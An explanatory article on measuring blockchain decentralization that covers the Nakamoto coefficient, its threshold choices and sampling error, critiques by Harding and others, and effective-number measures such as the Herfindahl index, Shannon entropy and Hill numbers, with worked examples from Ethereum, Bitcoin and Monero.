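# The Nakamoto coefficient and other measures of effective decentralization

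## Why is the number of participants a poor guide to who controls a system?

Decentralization means spreading power over a system among many holders so that no single one can direct or stop it. Engineers use the word mostly for blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers keep in agreement without a central bookkeeper. The easiest way to measure decentralization is to count the participants, but this often misleads because one organisation can run thousands of participants, and one large participant can outweigh thousands of small ones. Measures of effective decentralization are meant to correct for this. The best known is the Nakamoto coefficient, which is the smallest number of entities whose combined share is enough to control or block a system. An entity is a person or organisation that acts as one decision-maker, however many accounts or machines it runs. Other measures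 express an unequal distribution of power as an equivalent number of equal holders.

About a million validators vote on new blocks in Ethereum, a large blockchain, but a few organisations control many of those votes. *A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship* (Jiang, Yeo and Wen, 2026) attributes 22.3% of the votes to Lido, a service that pools customers' coins, 8.3% to the exchange Binance, and 5.2% to ether.fi, another pooling service. Stopping Ethereum from finalizing its history takes a little over a third of the votes, so these three entities, with 35.8% between them, could do it.

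Ethereum has about a million validators partly because of an accounting rule. Until May 2025 it gave no validator credit for more than 32 ether, so an owner of 32,000 ether had to run a thousand validators to use it all. The Pectra upgrade raised the cap to 2,048 ether, which lets an owner merge 64 old validators into one. Benseddik, Kraner and Tessone (2026), in *When Staking Rewards Compound*, count over 920,000 active validators and call the number inflated by the old cap. They put the total at stake in April 2026 at 38.8 million ether. That would fill about 1.2 million validators at 32 ether each or fewer than 19,000 at 2,048 each, and the same owners would have the same voting power either way.

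People can also inflate a head count on purpose. In an open network, anyone can create as many identities as they like and try to outvote everyone else, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Blockchains guard against this by tying votes to something scarce, either computing power or coins. But once votes carry different weights, the number of voters is a poor guide to who controls the network. *How Does Stake Distribution Influence Consensus?* (Motepalli and Jacobsen, 2023) gives the extreme case of a network with 1,000 validators, one of which holds 90% of the weight.

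### How a blockchain agrees on its history

A blockchain records transactions in blocks, each of which refers to the block before it. The computers that hold copies of the blockchain need a rule for choosing the next block, and the rule has to work when messages arrive late and some participants cheat.

Bitcoin uses proof of work, in which participants called miners race to find a number that, combined with the contents of a block, gives a result below a set target. They can find it only by trial and error, so a miner with a tenth of the computing power finds about a tenth of the blocks. If there are two versions of the transaction history, the software follows the one that took more total computing work to produce.

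A small miner working alone might wait years to find a block, so most join a pool, which combines many miners' computing power under one operator and shares out the rewards. According to b10c.me's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025), pools produce the block templates and choose which transactions to include, though a few small pools let their members build their own templates. One operator can therefore decide what goes into the blocks that a great many machines mine. In a 2026 snapshot from Hashrate Index's *Top Bitcoin Mining Pools*, Foundry had 26.6% of the computing power, AntPool 21.0% and F2Pool 16.4%, a combined 64%.

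Ethereum has used a different rule, proof of stake, since September 2022. Validators lock up coins as a stake and vote in proportion to it. The protocol picks one validator at a time to propose a block, at random but weighted by stake, and the others vote on it. When votes carrying two thirds of all stake support one checkpoint in the chain and then the next, the earlier blocks become final. Validators who vote for two conflicting versions of the chain forfeit some or all of their stake.

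Many coin owners would rather not run a validator themselves. The usual alternative is liquid staking, in which the owner deposits coins with a pool, the pool delegates them to operators who run the validators, and the owner gets a tradeable token as a claim on the deposit (Yang, Yaish and colleagues, *Your Loss is My Gain*, 2026). Pooled and liquid staking have together held about half of Ethereum's stake since the change of rule. *Market Inefficiency in Cryptoasset Markets* (2026) explains that Lido, a liquid staking pool, allocates deposits to operators through programs that run on the blockchain. This leaves some doubt about whether Lido or its operators should count as the decision-maker. Jiang and colleagues count Lido as one entity, which makes sense if the danger is that someone captures Lido, but the operators should be counted individually if the danger is that they collude.

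Every miner and validator also depends on client software, the program that checks blocks and takes part in the protocol for them. The ethereum.org guide *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense* points out that if most validators run the same client, a bug in it could make the network finalize an incorrect chain, even if nobody cheats.

### Taking control and blocking

An attacker who takes control of a blockchain can make it confirm something it should not, such as a rewritten history in which a payment never happened. Blocking a blockchain means halting it or keeping certain transactions out. Even an attacker with full control cannot create coins at will or empty other people's accounts, because every client rejects a transaction without a valid signature.

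In Bitcoin the control threshold, the share of power needed to make the system act, is just over half, but the danger starts well below that. Suppose an attacker with a share p of the computing power is working on a rival history that is z blocks behind. If p is below one half, the chance of ever catching up is (p/(1 − p))^z, which shrinks quickly as z grows. If p is one half or more, the attacker is certain to catch up eventually. An attacker with 40% who starts six blocks behind succeeds about 9% of the time. The odds are much better for one who begins mining in secret before those six blocks exist. According to b10c.me, a pool with 40% has roughly an even chance of out-competing everyone else for six blocks, the number that recipients of a payment customarily wait for.

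A majority of miners can also censor a transaction by refusing to build on any block that contains it. If some miners only switch off, Bitcoin keeps running because the rest still find blocks, though more slowly until the software lowers the difficulty. In Bitcoin, it is therefore hard to separate the control threshold from the blocking threshold, which is the share whose refusal or absence stops the system from acting.

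Many proof-of-stake systems do separate them. They confirm a block only when two thirds of the voting weight supports it, a figure that comes from older work on agreement among computers some of which may lie. Call the required share q. Any two groups that each hold q of the votes must overlap by at least 2q − 1, so two conflicting blocks can both pass only if voters with that much weight vote for both. Meanwhile, holders of anything more than 1 − q can prevent confirmation by staying silent. Raising q makes conflicting confirmations harder to produce and makes silence more powerful. The two quantities are equal at q = 2/3, where each is one third, and no other choice of q tolerates as many dishonest voters on both counts. Hence the classical result, as Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026), in *Defining Decentralization*, state it: no system can guarantee agreement once adversaries make up a third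 of the participants. (Whether exactly a third is enough to block depends on whether the rule asks for "at least" or "more than" two thirds.)

Ethereum also has a threshold at one half, because it keeps adding blocks while waiting for finality. The table combines the powers listed in the ethereum.org guide with the shares Jiang and colleagues report.

| Share of stake | What its holders can do | Fewest entities needed |
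|---|---|---|
| Over one third | Prevent blocks from becoming final | 3 |
| Over one half | Also censor transactions and choose the new blocks | 7 |
| Two thirds | Also rewrite blocks that were already final | More than 10 |

The ten largest entities together hold 55.3%, so reaching two thirds would take more than ten. The same shares give three quite different counts depending on the threshold, so a count of entities is useful only when the threshold is stated. The thresholds also vary between systems. In the ten blockchains that Motepalli and Jacobsen examine, a third of the weight is enough to censor as well as to halt the chain, because every block needs a two-thirds vote and the objectors can reject any block they dislike.

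Holders of a little over a third of Ethereum's stake can do more than prevent blocks from becoming final if they also control the timing of messages. They can show one block to half of the honest validators and a conflicting block to the other half, then vote for both. If they hold 34% of the stake, each block gets 34% plus half of the remaining 66%, or 67%, and both become final. The attackers would lose their whole stake, and the community would have to agree outside the system on which block to keep. Attackers who simply withhold their votes can prevent finalization only temporarily, because Ethereum's inactivity leak gradually drains the stake of validators who fail to vote until they hold less than a third and the rest can finalize again.

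Validators who have enough combined power to pass a threshold may still not want to do so. Jiang and colleagues analyse a scheme in which validators sign up, in random order, to a coalition that shuts everyone else out and keeps the rewards. If the coalition has to be very large to escape detection, the biggest holders can expect to earn less from the scheme than from acting honestly, because there is little to take from the few who are excluded and a big holder who signs up too late gets nothing. The smaller validators then struggle to reach the threshold without them. Some concentration of power may therefore deter this particular attack. However, the result depends on the random order, and a large holder who could bribe its way to the front would face different odds.

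### m-of-n control

The same arithmetic applies outside blockchains wherever several people must approve an action. Under m-of-n control, any m of the n keyholders can make the system act. For example, a company might require five of nine directors to sign before money leaves an account. Each keyholder's vote has equal weight, so control can be measured by counting keyholders, provided they have no links to one another.

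If n holders have one key each and m keys are needed to act, then n − m + 1 holders can block action by refusing, because fewer than m keys remain. The two thresholds add up to n + 1, so each extra key required to act reduces the number needed to block by one.

| Rule | Keys needed to act | Keys needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 |
| 6-of-9 | 6 | 4 |
| 9-of-9 | 9 | 1 |

Five is also the lowest requirement, with nine holders, that prevents two separate groups from approving contradictory orders.

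Raising the threshold from five to six of nine key holders makes misuse less likely but deadlock more likely. Suppose each holder independently has a one-in-ten chance of being corrupt. The chance that enough are corrupt to misuse the system is about 9 in 10,000 under 5-of-9 and less than 1 in 10,000 under 6-of-9. Now suppose instead that each has a one-in-ten chance of being unreachable when needed. The chance of deadlock rises from 9 in 10,000 under 5-of-9 to 83 in 10,000 under 6-of-9. Unless its designers add an inactivity leak, an m-of-n rule also keeps requiring the same number of keys after some are permanently lost.

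If the holders are not separate, the number of entities needed to act or block changes even though the written rule stays the same. Suppose one organisation quietly controls three of the nine keys. Under 5-of-9, it needs two other holders to either act or block, so three entities are enough for either. Under 6-of-9, it takes four entities to act but only two to block.

If several parties must approve the use of AI compute, the chips on which developers train and run AI models, the number of parties may overstate how many of them act independently.

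### Which kind of decentralization the measures address

Decentralization has no agreed definition, and some of the confusion about head counts comes from using the word for several properties. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, separated three of them in a 2017 essay, *The Meaning of Decentralization*. Axelsen, Jensen and Ross (2022) summarise his distinction in *When is a DAO Decentralized?* The architectural sense concerns how many computers make up the system, the political sense how many people or organisations control those computers, and the logical sense whether the interface and data form a single object or many. A blockchain run by one company on 10,000 machines would be architecturally decentralized but politically centralized. A blockchain is logically centralized even when thousands of strangers run it, because its purpose is to have everyone agree on one ledger.

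The Nakamoto coefficient and related measures address the political sense of decentralization. *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, an essay from the venture-capital firm a16z, argues that only this sense of the three should be called decentralization, because computer science already has better words, such as "redundant" and "fault tolerant", for a system with many machines. That seems right as a matter of vocabulary, but the machines still affect how many entities should be counted as having control. If many entities rent their computers from one hosting company, that company can switch them all off, so the system's architecture affects who has political control.

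The political sense itself covers several kinds of power. *SoK* (Zhang, Ma and Liu, 2022), a survey of the field, distinguishes decentralization of consensus, network, governance, wealth and transactions. It finds that most research deals with consensus, meaning how evenly mining or voting power is spread. A system can spread that power evenly while a small group of developers decides what the software does.

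Szeląg and colleagues object to measuring decentralization by shares because shares describe each holder separately and leave out the relations between holders. Their example is federated learning, a way of training a machine-learning model in which the data stay on users' own devices and a central server combines the results. People often call it decentralized because the data are in many places, yet every device depends on the one server. A table of how much data each user holds would show the data spread widely but would omit the server.

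## How is the Nakamoto coefficient calculated, and what does it leave out?

Balaji Srinivasan and Leland Lee of the company 21 Inc. proposed the Nakamoto coefficient in a 2017 blog post, *Quantifying Decentralization*, and named it after Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin. Their method lists a blockchain's essential subsystems and finds, for each one, the fewest entities an attacker would have to compromise to control 51% of it. The lowest of these numbers is the coefficient for the whole system, on the reasoning that an attacker who controls any essential subsystem controls the whole system.

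Srinivasan and Lee first tried the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. It is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and close to 1 when one holder has nearly everything. It does not measure how many targets an attacker would need to compromise. In their hypothetical example, ten miners with a Gini coefficient of 0.7 look less concentrated than a thousand exchanges with 0.8, yet an attacker might need to compromise only 3 of the miners but 57 of the exchanges. The Gini coefficient also depends a lot on who is included in the population. For bitcoin ownership, it exceeds 0.99 if the population includes everyone on Earth, because most people own none. Adding people who hold nothing leaves the Nakamoto coefficient unchanged.

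### Why Bitcoin and Ethereum both scored 1

Srinivasan and Lee looked at six subsystems: mining, client software, developers, exchanges, nodes (the computers that hold copies of the blockchain) and ownership of coins. Bitcoin and Ethereum each scored 1 because of their client software. Most Bitcoin nodes ran Bitcoin Core, and 76% of Ethereum nodes ran geth, so a compromise of either program would have affected a majority of its network. The other subsystems scored higher. Bitcoin mining, for example, scored 5.

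Srinivasan and Lee acknowledged that the coefficient depends on which subsystems are counted. Someone who sees no danger in a dominant client can leave out that subsystem and get a higher score. Someone who counts "founder and spokesman" as a subsystem gets 1 for Ethereum, because Vitalik Buterin alone fills that role. Counting mining by country gave 1 for Bitcoin, since more than half of the mining was in China at the time. Srinivasan and Lee took no position on which list of subsystems is right. Szeląg and colleagues argue more broadly that the coefficient measures only concentration within a blockchain's architecture and doesn't assess the architecture itself.

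Ju, Valavi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?*, also point out that the coefficient assumes a threshold at which a coalition gains control of the system. Some of the six subsystems have no such threshold. Voting on blocks has one, but a group of exchanges with 51% of the trading volume cannot change anything in Bitcoin's ledger. Similarly, two developers had written more than half of the changes to geth, but this did not let them force anyone to install the next version.

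The client result is also open to dispute because a program is not an entity. *Against the Minimum Majority Measure*, David Harding's reply to the 2017 post, argues that a single main program can even make Bitcoin safer. Developers check each other's changes and can raise the alarm, and a second program would give them more code to check. Two programs meant to enforce identical rules might also differ by accident and split the network. These are good reasons not to read the score of 1 as "one person controls Bitcoin". A bug in a program that nearly everyone runs is still a danger, but it comes from a shared dependency, which counting decision-makers measures poorly.

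Most later work applies the coefficient to mining or voting power alone, where the threshold is real.

### The formula

Write each entity's share as a fraction of the total and sort the shares from largest to smallest: p₁, p₂, and so on. Let t be the share that a coalition has to exceed. The Nakamoto coefficient for that threshold is

N(t) = the smallest k for which p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ > t.

Adding the largest shares first always gives the minimum number of entities, because no group of k entities can hold more than the k largest. If the k largest fall short of the threshold, every other group of that size does too.

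Take eight holders with 30%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 5%.

| Holders included | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the last one added | 30% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Running total | 30% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 100% |

The coefficient is 3 when the threshold is more than one half, because the top two hold exactly half. It is 2 when the threshold is more than one third. If the system needs two thirds of the votes to act, the coefficient is 4, because the top three hold only 65%.

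Small differences in wording can change the result. Srinivasan and Lee use a threshold of 51%, and Ju and colleagues use "at least 0.51", while most other definitions require more than half. If the two largest holders have 50.5% between them, the coefficient is 2 under "more than half" and 3 under "at least 51%". For Bitcoin, "more than half" is the better rule because any lead in computing power, however small, is eventually enough.

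Rounding causes a similar problem at the one-third threshold. Motepalli and Jacobsen wrote in 2023 that Lido's 32.7% of Ethereum's validators made the coefficient for halting the chain effectively 1, but their formula requires at least a third, so the coefficient was 2.

### Scores with different thresholds

Two blockchains can have the same Nakamoto coefficient and very different distributions of power. In June 2026, *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization*, a tracker run by the mining-equipment company D-Central, gave Bitcoin a coefficient of 3, the number of pools needed to produce more than half of the blocks. Ethereum's coefficient is also 3 on the stake shares that Jiang and colleagues report, but that is the number of entities needed to hold more than one third of the stake. With a threshold of one half for both chains, Bitcoin's coefficient is still 3 but Ethereum's is 7. With a threshold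 of one third, Ethereum's is still 3 but Bitcoin's is 2. The three Bitcoin pools acting together could rewrite the chain's recent history, whereas the three Ethereum entities could do little more than delay finality.

Writers also use different thresholds for the Nakamoto coefficient. *FairWave* (2026), which proposes a new way for validators to agree on blocks, uses one-third. The security firm Trail of Bits defines the coefficient as the fewest entities needed to disrupt a system, which may be far fewer than the number needed to control it. The Blockchain Technology Lab's *Metrics*, a guide to the lab's measurement software, uses the name only for a threshold of more than 50% and calls the measure at any other threshold the tau-decentralization index.

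The choice of threshold can even change how blockchains rank. Motepalli and Jacobsen calculated both coefficients for ten chains in December 2023, counting each validator separately. Six of the chains are shown here.

| Blockchain | Validators | Fewest with one third | Fewest with two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aptos | 144 | 18 | 38 |
| Osmosis | 150 | 10 | 42 |
| Celo | 84 | 10 | 33 |
| Axelar | 75 | 10 | 28 |
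| Cosmos | 180 | 7 | 24 |
| Polygon | 105 | 4 | 11 |

Aptos was the hardest of these networks to block and the second hardest to control, after Osmosis. Osmosis, Celo and Axelar had the same blocking score, but controlling Osmosis would have taken 50% more validators than controlling Axelar. Cosmos had the most validators but the second-lowest scores on both measures.

### Sampling error in mining

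A proof-of-stake blockchain records how much stake each validator has, but a proof-of-work blockchain doesn't record miners' computing power, so researchers infer it from the number of blocks each pool finds. That number depends partly on luck. Bitcoin miners find about 144 blocks a day. A group of pools with half of the computing power will find 72 of them on average, but on any one day it could easily find anywhere from 60 to 84, or 42% to 58%.

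*Statistical Confidence in Mining Power Estimates for PoW Blockchains* (Milad, Karakostas and colleagues, 2024) tests how much luck in finding blocks affects the coefficient. Suppose the top four pools found more than half of a day's blocks, so the coefficient for that day is 4. The estimate fails the test if pools with only half of the mining power would have more than a 5% chance of finding at least that many blocks. To pass on one day's blocks, the top pools need about 83 out of 144, or 58%. Over a week 53% is enough, because luck evens out.

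Between 2018 and 2023, fewer than half of Bitcoin's daily estimates passed, compared with about 80% of its weekly ones. Some estimates failed even with a month of blocks. Estimates for blockchains that produce blocks faster passed much more often, including about 90% of daily estimates for Ethereum, which still used mining for most of that period. Srinivasan and Lee's score of 5 for Bitcoin mining apparently came from one day's blocks, and Milad and colleagues could not rule out that the true figure was 4. Milad and colleagues would like researchers to publish a range of plausible values, but "reluctantly" recommend using at least seven days of blocks for those who publish a single number.

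A week of data can still be too little to show whether a coalition near the threshold has passed it. In the 2026 snapshot from Hashrate Index, Foundry found 268 blocks in a week and AntPool found 212, together 47.6% of about 1,008. Two pools with exactly half of the power would find that few or fewer in about 7% of weeks, so a test at the 5% level cannot rule out a coefficient of 2. D-Central's monthly figures do rule it out for the period they cover. The same two pools found 1,993 of about 4,320 blocks, or 46.1%. If they had half of the power, they would find so few less than once in a million months.

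Milad and colleagues also conclude that single-number estimates make mining look less centralized than it is. Over two weeks in January 2019, their ranges at the 5% level often extended below the reported value and never above it. This seems to be at least partly an artefact of their published code. If the data cannot show that the top four pools have a majority, the true coefficient might be five. But the code adds pools until the test passes and then subtracts one, so a range that should reach five can stop at four. Daily rankings also introduce a bias in the other direction, because pools can rank high partly through luck that day, which makes the top few look stronger than they are. The advice to use a longer window is sound despite these problems.

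### Harding's objections

Harding, a technical writer on Bitcoin, dislikes naming the measure after Nakamoto and calls it the "minimum majority measure". His more serious complaint is that all six of Srinivasan and Lee's inputs depend on what people choose to reveal.

| Subsystem | What Srinivasan and Lee counted | Why Harding distrusts it |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Blocks, by the name the miner writes in them | Miners do not have to give a name |
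| Client software | Nodes, by the version they report | People routinely fake the version |
| Developers | Code changes, by stated author | Some developers use false names |
| Nodes | Internet addresses, by country | Operators can fake addresses, at some cost |
| Exchanges | Trading volume, as reported by each exchange | Some exchanges have published fake volumes |
| Ownership | Coins held at each address | One owner can have many addresses |

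The Nakamoto coefficient for Bitcoin mining depends on which pools are counted as one. b10c.me found in April 2025 that several smaller pools appeared to be passing on AntPool's work under their own names. Counted by name, Foundry had about 30% of Bitcoin's computing power, AntPool 19% and ViaBTC 14.5%, so it took two or three pools to reach a majority, depending on rounding. With the suspected proxies counted as part of AntPool, AntPool and Foundry each had more than 30%, and the coefficient was clearly two.

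The best reply to this objection is that merging two entities that secretly belong together can lower the coefficient or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. If hidden ownership is the main worry, a coefficient based on public names is therefore an upper limit. A low score then indicates concentration whatever the names conceal, but a high score proves little until someone has grouped the names that belong to the same entity (clustering). The upper limit may not hold if miners use false names, since a small miner could sign its blocks with a big pool's name. The objection is weaker in proof of stake, because the protocol records the stake and only the owners' identities are in doubt.

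Harding also thinks several of these things should be impossible to measure. Ideally, he writes, Bitcoin would have many small, anonymous miners, and nobody could see who owned which coins. Miners who put their names in blocks make themselves targets.

Monero, a cryptocurrency designed for privacy, is close to Harding's ideal. Its blocks do not name the pool that found them. In August 2025, a rival blockchain network called Qubic directed its miners at Monero and announced a "51% takeover", and several news outlets repeated the figure. Public dashboards could not settle whether it was true. In *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, Lee and Kim (2025) had to combine records from Monero nodes, data that volunteers had intercepted from Qubic's network, and keys that Qubic disclosed after the end of each week. They attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic, or 23.4%. Its share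 passed 50% in some hours but never reached 51% over a day or a week. Even the hourly peaks may be partly luck, because Monero miners find only about 30 blocks an hour, and a miner with 35% of the power would find more than half of them in a few hours out of every hundred.

Whether anonymity helps depends on the threat. It protects miners from a government or criminal who wants to coerce them, which seems to be the threat Harding has in mind. When the attacker is a miner, anonymity protects the attacker and also makes a false claim of control hard to refute.

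But Harding mainly argues that a miner without a majority can still undo a payment if it is willing to risk losing money. His rule of thumb is that payments are quite safe after six blocks if no miner has more than 10%. In D-Central's monthly figures, four pools had more than that.

A coefficient of 3 may give little protection, as the catch-up formula from the previous section shows. Two pools that together have 46.1% of the power and start six blocks behind have a (0.461/0.539)⁶ chance of eventually catching up, or about 39%. A miner with 10% has a chance of about two in a million. The risk rises steeply but smoothly as the share grows, but the coefficient is based only on the share at which success becomes certain.

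Qubic's campaign supports Harding's points about both the damage and the cost. Qubic used selfish mining, in which a miner temporarily withholds the blocks it finds, then publishes them to displace blocks that others have found. Forks in Monero's chain are normally one block long, but Lee and Kim found longer ones when Qubic was most active. In the standard model of selfish mining, a miner who loses every tie with other miners profits only if it has more than a third of the mining power. Qubic lost most ties that other miners could decide, and it had about 28% of the power during its most active periods. It earned 11,045 blocks, 4% fewer than the roughly 11,505 it would have earned by mining honestly. That loss is small for anyone who wants publicity or wishes to harm a competitor.

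A defender of the coefficient can answer that half is still a meaningful threshold because, as Harding himself says, an attacker above it can in theory rewrite as much history as it likes at no extra cost. Publishing the coefficient for several thresholds, along with the largest single share, would address much of his objection.

### What the count ignores

The coefficient does not depend on how power is divided outside the smallest coalition. Suppose 35 holders with 1% each replaced the five smallest of the eight holders. The coefficient for more than half would still be 3. But if the three largest holders then went offline, 18 holders would be needed for a majority of the remaining power, compared with two of the original five.

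Ju and colleagues ran this test on seven real blockchains. They removed the smallest majority coalition from each day's data and compared the scores before and after. For three of the seven, the coefficients before and after had almost no correlation. Shannon entropy, which takes every share into account, did far better, with correlations between 0.71 and 1.00. This matters most to people who want to know whether a system would survive losing its biggest members, and may matter less to those worried about collusion among them.

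How the remaining mining power is divided can also affect whether an attack works. *Mining Power Destruction Attacks in the Presence of Petty-Compliant Mining Pools* (2025) analyses selfish mining when some pools are willing to depart slightly from the rules for a little extra income. For an attacker of a given size, the attack is more likely to succeed when the other pools are smaller and more numerous. Splitting up the other pools can therefore make Bitcoin more vulnerable while its coefficient stays the same or rises.

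The coefficient also ignores how hard it is to capture each member of a coalition. Suppose the holder with 30% costs ten times as much to bribe or hack as each of the others. The cheapest majority then consists of the holders with 20%, 15%, 10% and 10%. That coalition has four members instead of three but costs a third as much. When costs differ, adding the largest shares first may not find the cheapest attack.

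A higher coefficient does not always make an attack more expensive, either. Newman (2023) argues that when miners are all small, as Bitcoin's design intended, corrupting a majority of them is cheap and hard to prevent. This is probably because a small miner's choice hardly affects whether the attack succeeds, so a modest bribe may be enough. An attacker can also capture several members at once. Ju and colleagues mention the Ronin blockchain, where hackers took over five validators through one vulnerability in 2022 and stole more than $625 million.

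Finally, counting entities does not show whether they would work together. Large pools compete for the same customers, and an attack could ruin the value of the coins they are paid in. A single pool with a majority would not need partners. Harding recalls that GHash.io gained a majority of Bitcoin's computing power after it had already carried out a $100,000 double spend, in which the same coins are used to pay two people. Bitcoin's mining coefficient was then 1, yet the network survived. Miners can leave a pool they distrust, so a pool's share overstates the power it could keep during an open attack.

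Secret cooperation makes the coefficient too high. If the five smallest of the eight holders secretly acted as one, they would have 35% of the power and be the largest entity in the system. The coefficient would drop from 3 to 2 for control of more than half the power, and from 2 to 1 for more than one third. The five could then block the system on their own, even though none of them had been in the smallest coalition.

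## What is an effective number, and when does it disagree with the Nakamoto coefficient?

An effective number is the number of equal holders that would give the same value of a chosen concentration index as the actual, unequal holders. It takes every share into account, whereas the Nakamoto coefficient depends only on the largest holders. A system with an effective number of 5.6 is, on that index, more concentrated than one with six equal holders and less concentrated than one with five.

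### Deriving an effective number

Any index of concentration or diversity can be converted into an effective number. *Entropy and diversity* (Jost, 2006) calculates the index for D holders with a share of 1/D each, sets the result equal to the actual value of the index, and solves for D, which is the effective number.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to measure market concentration, is the sum of the squared shares. For D equal holders it is D × (1/D)², or 1/D. The eight holders from the previous section, with 30%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 5%, have an HHI of 0.18. Setting 1/D = 0.18 gives an effective number of about 5.6. (Economists often square percentages instead of fractions, which turns 0.18 into 1,800.)

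Shannon entropy comes from information theory and measures uncertainty, here about which holder a randomly chosen vote belongs to. Its formula is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ).

The entropy H of D equal holders is ln D, so the effective number is e^H. The eight holders have an entropy of 1.88 and an effective number of about 6.5. Many writers use base-2 logarithms, which give the eight holders an entropy of 2.71 bits and the same effective number, since 2^2.71 is also about 6.5.

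Converting the raw indices to effective numbers matters because the indices are not counts. Jost compares them to the radius of a sphere, which rises with the volume but gives wrong results if used in its place. Eight equal holders have an entropy of 3 bits and sixteen have 4 bits, so doubling the holders raises the entropy by only a third, while the effective number doubles from 8 to 16.

Converting the HHI to an effective number also makes very decentralized systems easier to compare. Ju and colleagues object that the HHI compares such systems poorly because it shrinks towards zero as the number of holders grows. But HHIs of 0.001 and 0.0005 convert to 1,000 and 2,000 equal holders.

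### The Hill family

The ecologist Mark Hill showed in 1973 that one formula covers both of these effective numbers and many others. Raise each share to a power q, called the order, and add up the results. For D equal holders the sum is D × (1/D)^q, or D^(1−q). Solving for D gives

D_q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₙ^q)^(1/(1−q)).

The order, q, determines how much weight large holders get. At order 0, every holder with a nonzero share contributes 1, so the result is the number of such holders. The formula is undefined at order 1, where it would divide by zero, but the result approaches e^H as q approaches 1. Order 2 gives one divided by the HHI. As q grows without limit, the largest share increasingly outweighs the others, and the result approaches one divided by that share.

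| Order | Formula | Eight holders | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Count of nonzero shares | 8 | How many holders take part at all |
| 1 | e^H | 6.5 | How hard it is to guess whose vote a random vote is |
| 2 | 1/HHI | 5.6 | How rarely two random votes belong to the same holder |
| Infinity | 1/p₁ | 3.3 | How small the largest holder is |

*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) defines a Hill number as one divided by an average share. For order 2, this is the average share held by the owner of a randomly chosen vote. That owner has a 30% chance of being the holder with 30%, a 20% chance of being the holder with 20%, and so on. The average is 18%, so the order-2 number is 1/0.18, or about 5.6. Order 1 uses the geometric mean of the shares with the same weights, about 15%, and order infinity uses the largest share, 30%.

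If these eight holders ran a blockchain that picks block proposers at random, weighted by stake, the 18% would also be the chance that two consecutive blocks have the same proposer.

Effective numbers never rise as the order rises, and they stay level only if all holders have equal shares, so the drop from 8 to 3.3 shows that the shares are unequal. *The Laakso–Taagepera Index in a Mean and Variance Framework* (Feld and Grofman, 2007) relates the order-2 number to the mean and variance of the shares. With n holders, this number equals n/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the shares divided by their mean. In the example, c² is 0.44, so the order-2 number is 8/1.44, or about 5.6.

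Splitting every holder into two equal halves doubles the effective number at every order. Jost considers this desirable, since an ecologist who counted the males and females of each species separately should find twice the diversity. On a blockchain, however, holders can double the score without any change in ownership if each divides their holdings equally between two accounts. Clustering accounts by owner is therefore as necessary for effective numbers as for the Nakamoto coefficient.

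### From species to parties

Ecologists have used the term "effective number of species" since the 1960s, and economists call the same thing a "numbers equivalent". *“Effective” Number of Parties* (Laakso and Taagepera, 1979) made the idea standard in political science. Laakso and Taagepera wanted to know whether having many parties makes a political system unstable, so they needed a count that reflected the parties' sizes. In Mexico, for instance, one party was so much larger than the rest that they thought "one-and-a-half-party system" might be a fair description. They calculated the number for 142 elections in 15 West European countries.

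Laakso and Taagepera borrowed the word "effective" partly from physics, where the effective value of an alternating current is the steady current that would produce the same heat. Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties*, a guide to the measure, warns against calling it "the number of effective parties", which would suggest that some parties count and others do not.

Their formula is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, which is the order-2 Hill number. Zhang and colleagues propose a decentralization index for blockchain transactions that equals the order-1 number, which is 2 raised to the power of the entropy in bits.

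### Entropy with a majority holder

Ju and colleagues recommend Shannon entropy as the general measure of decentralization. It rises when there are more holders or when their shares become more even, and it reflects small changes that leave the Nakamoto coefficient the same. If the three smallest of the eight holders merge into one with 15%, the Nakamoto coefficient for more than half stays at 3, but the order-1 number falls from 6.5 to 5.5 and the order-2 number from 5.6 to 5.1.

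However, Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues (2025) warn in *SoK: Measuring Blockchain Decentralization* that, with enough participants, entropy can reach any value even when one of them has a majority. Suppose one holder has 51%, enough for control, and n others split the remaining 49% equally. The entropy is −0.51 ln 0.51 − 0.49 ln(0.49/n), and the order-1 number is almost exactly 2 × n^0.49, which grows nearly as fast as the square root of n.

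| Small holders | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity | Nakamoto coefficient (over half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 100 | 19 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 182 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,742 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1 |

A system with one majority holder and a million small holders has an order-1 effective number of about 1,700. A system of 1,000 equal holders has an order-1 number of only 1,000, although a majority there requires 501 holders. Ranking by entropy therefore rates the first system as more decentralized, even though a single holder controls it.

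A million holders is realistic for coin ownership, but the problem also arises with far fewer. With twelve small holders beside the one with 51%, the order-1 number is 6.8, already higher than the 6.5 of the eight-holder example, so a dozen or so mining pools would be enough to produce a misleading ranking.

Morrison and Rosenberg (2023) explain in *Mathematical bounds on Shannon entropy* that once the largest share is fixed, entropy is highest when the other holders split the remainder equally, so the example is the worst case for its number of holders. This maximum keeps rising as the number of holders grows. A holder with share p adds p ln(1/p) to the entropy, and dividing the 49% among more holders increases ln(1/p) while their shares still total 49%. In the HHI, each small holder adds only p², so a million of them together add less than one millionth.

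Morrison and Rosenberg also describe two ecological communities, each with ten species and an entropy of about 0.75, so both have an order-1 effective number of 2.1. If the species were vote holders, the two largest in the first community would have 50% and 49.2% of the votes, and neither would have a majority alone. In the second, one holder would have 85%. The order-2 effective numbers differ, at 2.0 for the first community and 1.4 for the second.

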